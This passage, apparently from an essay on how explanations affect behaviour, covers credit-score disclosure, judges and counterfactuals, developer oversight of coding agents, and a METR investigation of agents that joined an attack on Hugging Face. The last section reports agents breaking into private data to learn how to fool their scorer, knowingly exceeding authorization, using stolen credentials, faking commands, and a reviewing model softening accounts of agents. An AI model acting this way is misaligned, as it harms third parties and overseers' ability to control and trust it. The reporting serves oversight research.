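Many American lenders use the FICO score, which the Fair Isaac Corporation calculates from a person's debts and payment history. In June 2015, the student lender Sallie Mae began to show customers their scores on its website, with two reason codes for the main factors behind each score. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2019) followed 406,994 borrowers for two years. All of them could view their scores, but only a randomly chosen group of about 90 per cent received quarterly emails telling them so.

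After a year, 21 per cent of the emailed group had looked at their score, about 8 percentage points more than in the control group. In the control group, 17.5 per cent had recently been at least 30 days late on a payment. The emails reduced this share by 0.7 percentage points, or about 2,300 people in the main emailed group of 326,609. If the emails worked only by getting people to look at the page, then among those they prompted to look, doing so cut the chance of a late payment by 9 percentage points and raised scores by an average of 8 points.

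The largest reduction in late payments, 3.2 points, was among people whose scores started between 600 and 638. Borrowers with lower scores gained less, perhaps because many were already more than 90 days behind. Across all borrowers, the effect on late payments was no longer statistically significant after two years, although the small rise in scores largely lasted.

Paying on time counts as improvement because it saves the borrower late fees and because lenders use the score to predict whether she will pay. Opening a credit card just to build a record would be closer to gaming. The emailed group was slightly more likely to have a card or similar account, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. They could see only what credit bureaus record, so they could not tell whether some borrowers paid on time by running down their savings.

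Whether the explanations caused the improvement is less clear. Everyone who viewed the page saw the score and the reason codes together, so the trial cannot fully separate their effects. But late payments also fell among people whose codes did not mention late payments, and among those whose codes cited only things they could not act on, such as a short credit history.

In a survey a year later, the emailed borrowers were 7 percentage points more likely than the control group to know roughly what their score was, and less likely to overestimate it. They were no better at saying which habits help a score, because over 90 per cent of the control group already knew the right answer on all but one question. This is weak evidence, since fewer than 1 per cent of borrowers answered the survey, but it suggests that people learned more about their own scores than about how scoring works.

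### Why the responses differed

The Colombian officials knew the exact formula, while the American borrowers saw only a score and two reasons. This comparison doesn't establish that full disclosure leads to gaming and partial disclosure to improvement, because the records differed as well. The Colombian officials could type in whatever answers they liked, whereas an American borrower's payment history comes from her lenders, so she usually has to pay on time to improve it. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model predicts the same pattern, because people in it cheat when cheating is the easier way to raise a score. A bank that relies on applicants' declared income should expect gaming closer to what happened in Colombia, even if it explains very little.

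Modern AI models are harder to understand than a points formula based on about 24 questions, so a household might not be able to work out which answer to change. An official with access to the software could still try different answers until the household qualified.

These cases also can't show how common gaming is. Researchers could detect the cheating in Colombia partly because they had access to the records, and some of it was crude enough to leave thousands of identical answers. A private lender that discovers gaming has good reason not to disclose it, because publishing the details would show other applicants what works.

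### Judges who set the counterfactual aside

There are fewer records of overseers, and the best study of judges is more like an interview than a record of real cases. Yaniv Yacoby and co-authors (2022) asked eight sitting American state judges to think aloud while they considered a pretrial risk tool's recommendations and the counterfactual explanations that came with them.

A counterfactual explanation could be useful to an overseer. If one missed court date makes the difference between release and detention, a judge might want to look into why the defendant missed it. But the explanations did not change the judges' decisions. The judges at first mistook the counterfactuals for real changes in the defendant's circumstances. Once they understood the counterfactuals, they ignored them because they saw their job as deciding about the actual person in front of them.

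A loan applicant reads a counterfactual as advice about what to change, but a judge cannot change a defendant's past. Although eight judges are too few to show how judges in general would respond, their responses show that a true explanation can have no effect because the person who receives it sees no use for it in her job.

### What developers check and what they skip

Software developers who use AI agents can reject an agent's work, correct it or stop the agent altogether. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. Most never made a point of reading an agent's reasoning while it worked. The researchers suspect that this was partly because the developers split work into small tasks that agents finished quickly. They put more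 effort into agreeing a plan beforehand and checking the result afterwards. The researchers found four shortcuts in how they checked:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done. One said, "I don't care what it does in between."
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's summaries and its stated reasons for signs of trouble.
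- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject. One released a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

An agent writes its plan before it does the work, so relying on the plan is the riskiest of these shortcuts when the agent departs from it. Skimming the agent's stated reasons is not much safer. One developer checked that the agent's changes matched the reasons it gave, but this shows only that the reasons and the changes are consistent. Another said that agents were wrong about why they had done something around 10 per cent of the time, but still sounded confident.

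Tests are better evidence because they run the code, though Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment showed how easily people assume that tests cover more than they do. One interviewed developer saw this problem and argued that people could stop reading the code altogether only if they took full responsibility for checking that the tests captured everything the product needed.

Developers also checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. This fits the decision model for the manager, in which a check is worth more when a missed fault would do more damage.

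Intervening created extra work for developers. One developer found that an agent rarely recovered when redirected halfway through a task, and so stopped it, rewrote the instructions and started again. Others had to review all the code after every correction, because the agent might have changed something else.

The interviews record what developers say they do. The researchers did not inspect the code, so nobody knows how many faults developers missed by taking shortcuts, or whether fuller explanations would have helped them catch those faults. Not watching may also be much riskier with agents that work for hours on large tasks.

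Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this kind of oversight gets worse with time because people who approve one request after another stop paying attention and lose the skills to spot mistakes. Developers may then train later systems on the careless approvals. This is a position paper that draws mostly on earlier research, and Passi also worked on the interview study, so it is not independent confirmation. One interview does fit the argument. A developer who wanted to make a change as small as a font size spent a long time working out the code an agent had written.

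### Reading an agent's reasoning to find its motive

Investigators who want to know why agents misbehaved have to rely on the agents' reasoning much more than the developers did, who could mostly skip it because they had the finished code to check. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning.

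The attack alone did not show whether the agents that broke into private datasets wanted answers to their tasks or information about how the automated scorer worked. The investigators had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or attempts as the main motive for about 30. The motive affects the fix, because locking away the answers would not stop an agent that is trying to learn how to fool the scorer.

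The reasoning also showed that agents often knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Without the reasoning, an overseer might have thought the agents had misunderstood the limits of their task, and might have tried to fix the problem with clearer instructions.

METR acknowledged that it had not had time to check the labels in detail and that the two main motives often seemed hard to tell apart. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents involved. Its accounts often favoured the agent it was reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with a harmless-sounding description, the model's account did not make the deception clear. A second reviewing agent then suggested that this account made the behaviour sound too serious. METR found no case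 of the model lying, but could not rule it out.

The investigators also could not run the main model behind the attack, so they could not check the reasoning with anything like a hint test. There is still some reason to trust the reasoning. The agents worked hard on ways to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked commands, all apparently small tests. Yet they seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning. METR does not know why, but the agents may have assumed that the scorer would not read it. If so, the reasoning was informative because the agents did not expect to be judged by it, and it could become less informative if they began to expect that.

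OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, agreed the questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledges that, when drafting the report, it took into account the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future.

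In the one major intervention the report records, OpenAI deactivated the main model and barred its own researchers from using it. METR's reading of the agents' motives is very unlikely to have prompted this, because the model was already unavailable when the investigators asked to use it. A large break-in is also reason enough to withdraw a model, whatever the agents' motives. OpenAI later drew on METR's findings for its own report, but the investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned repairs, so METR could not say whether the agents' written reasoning changed any of them.
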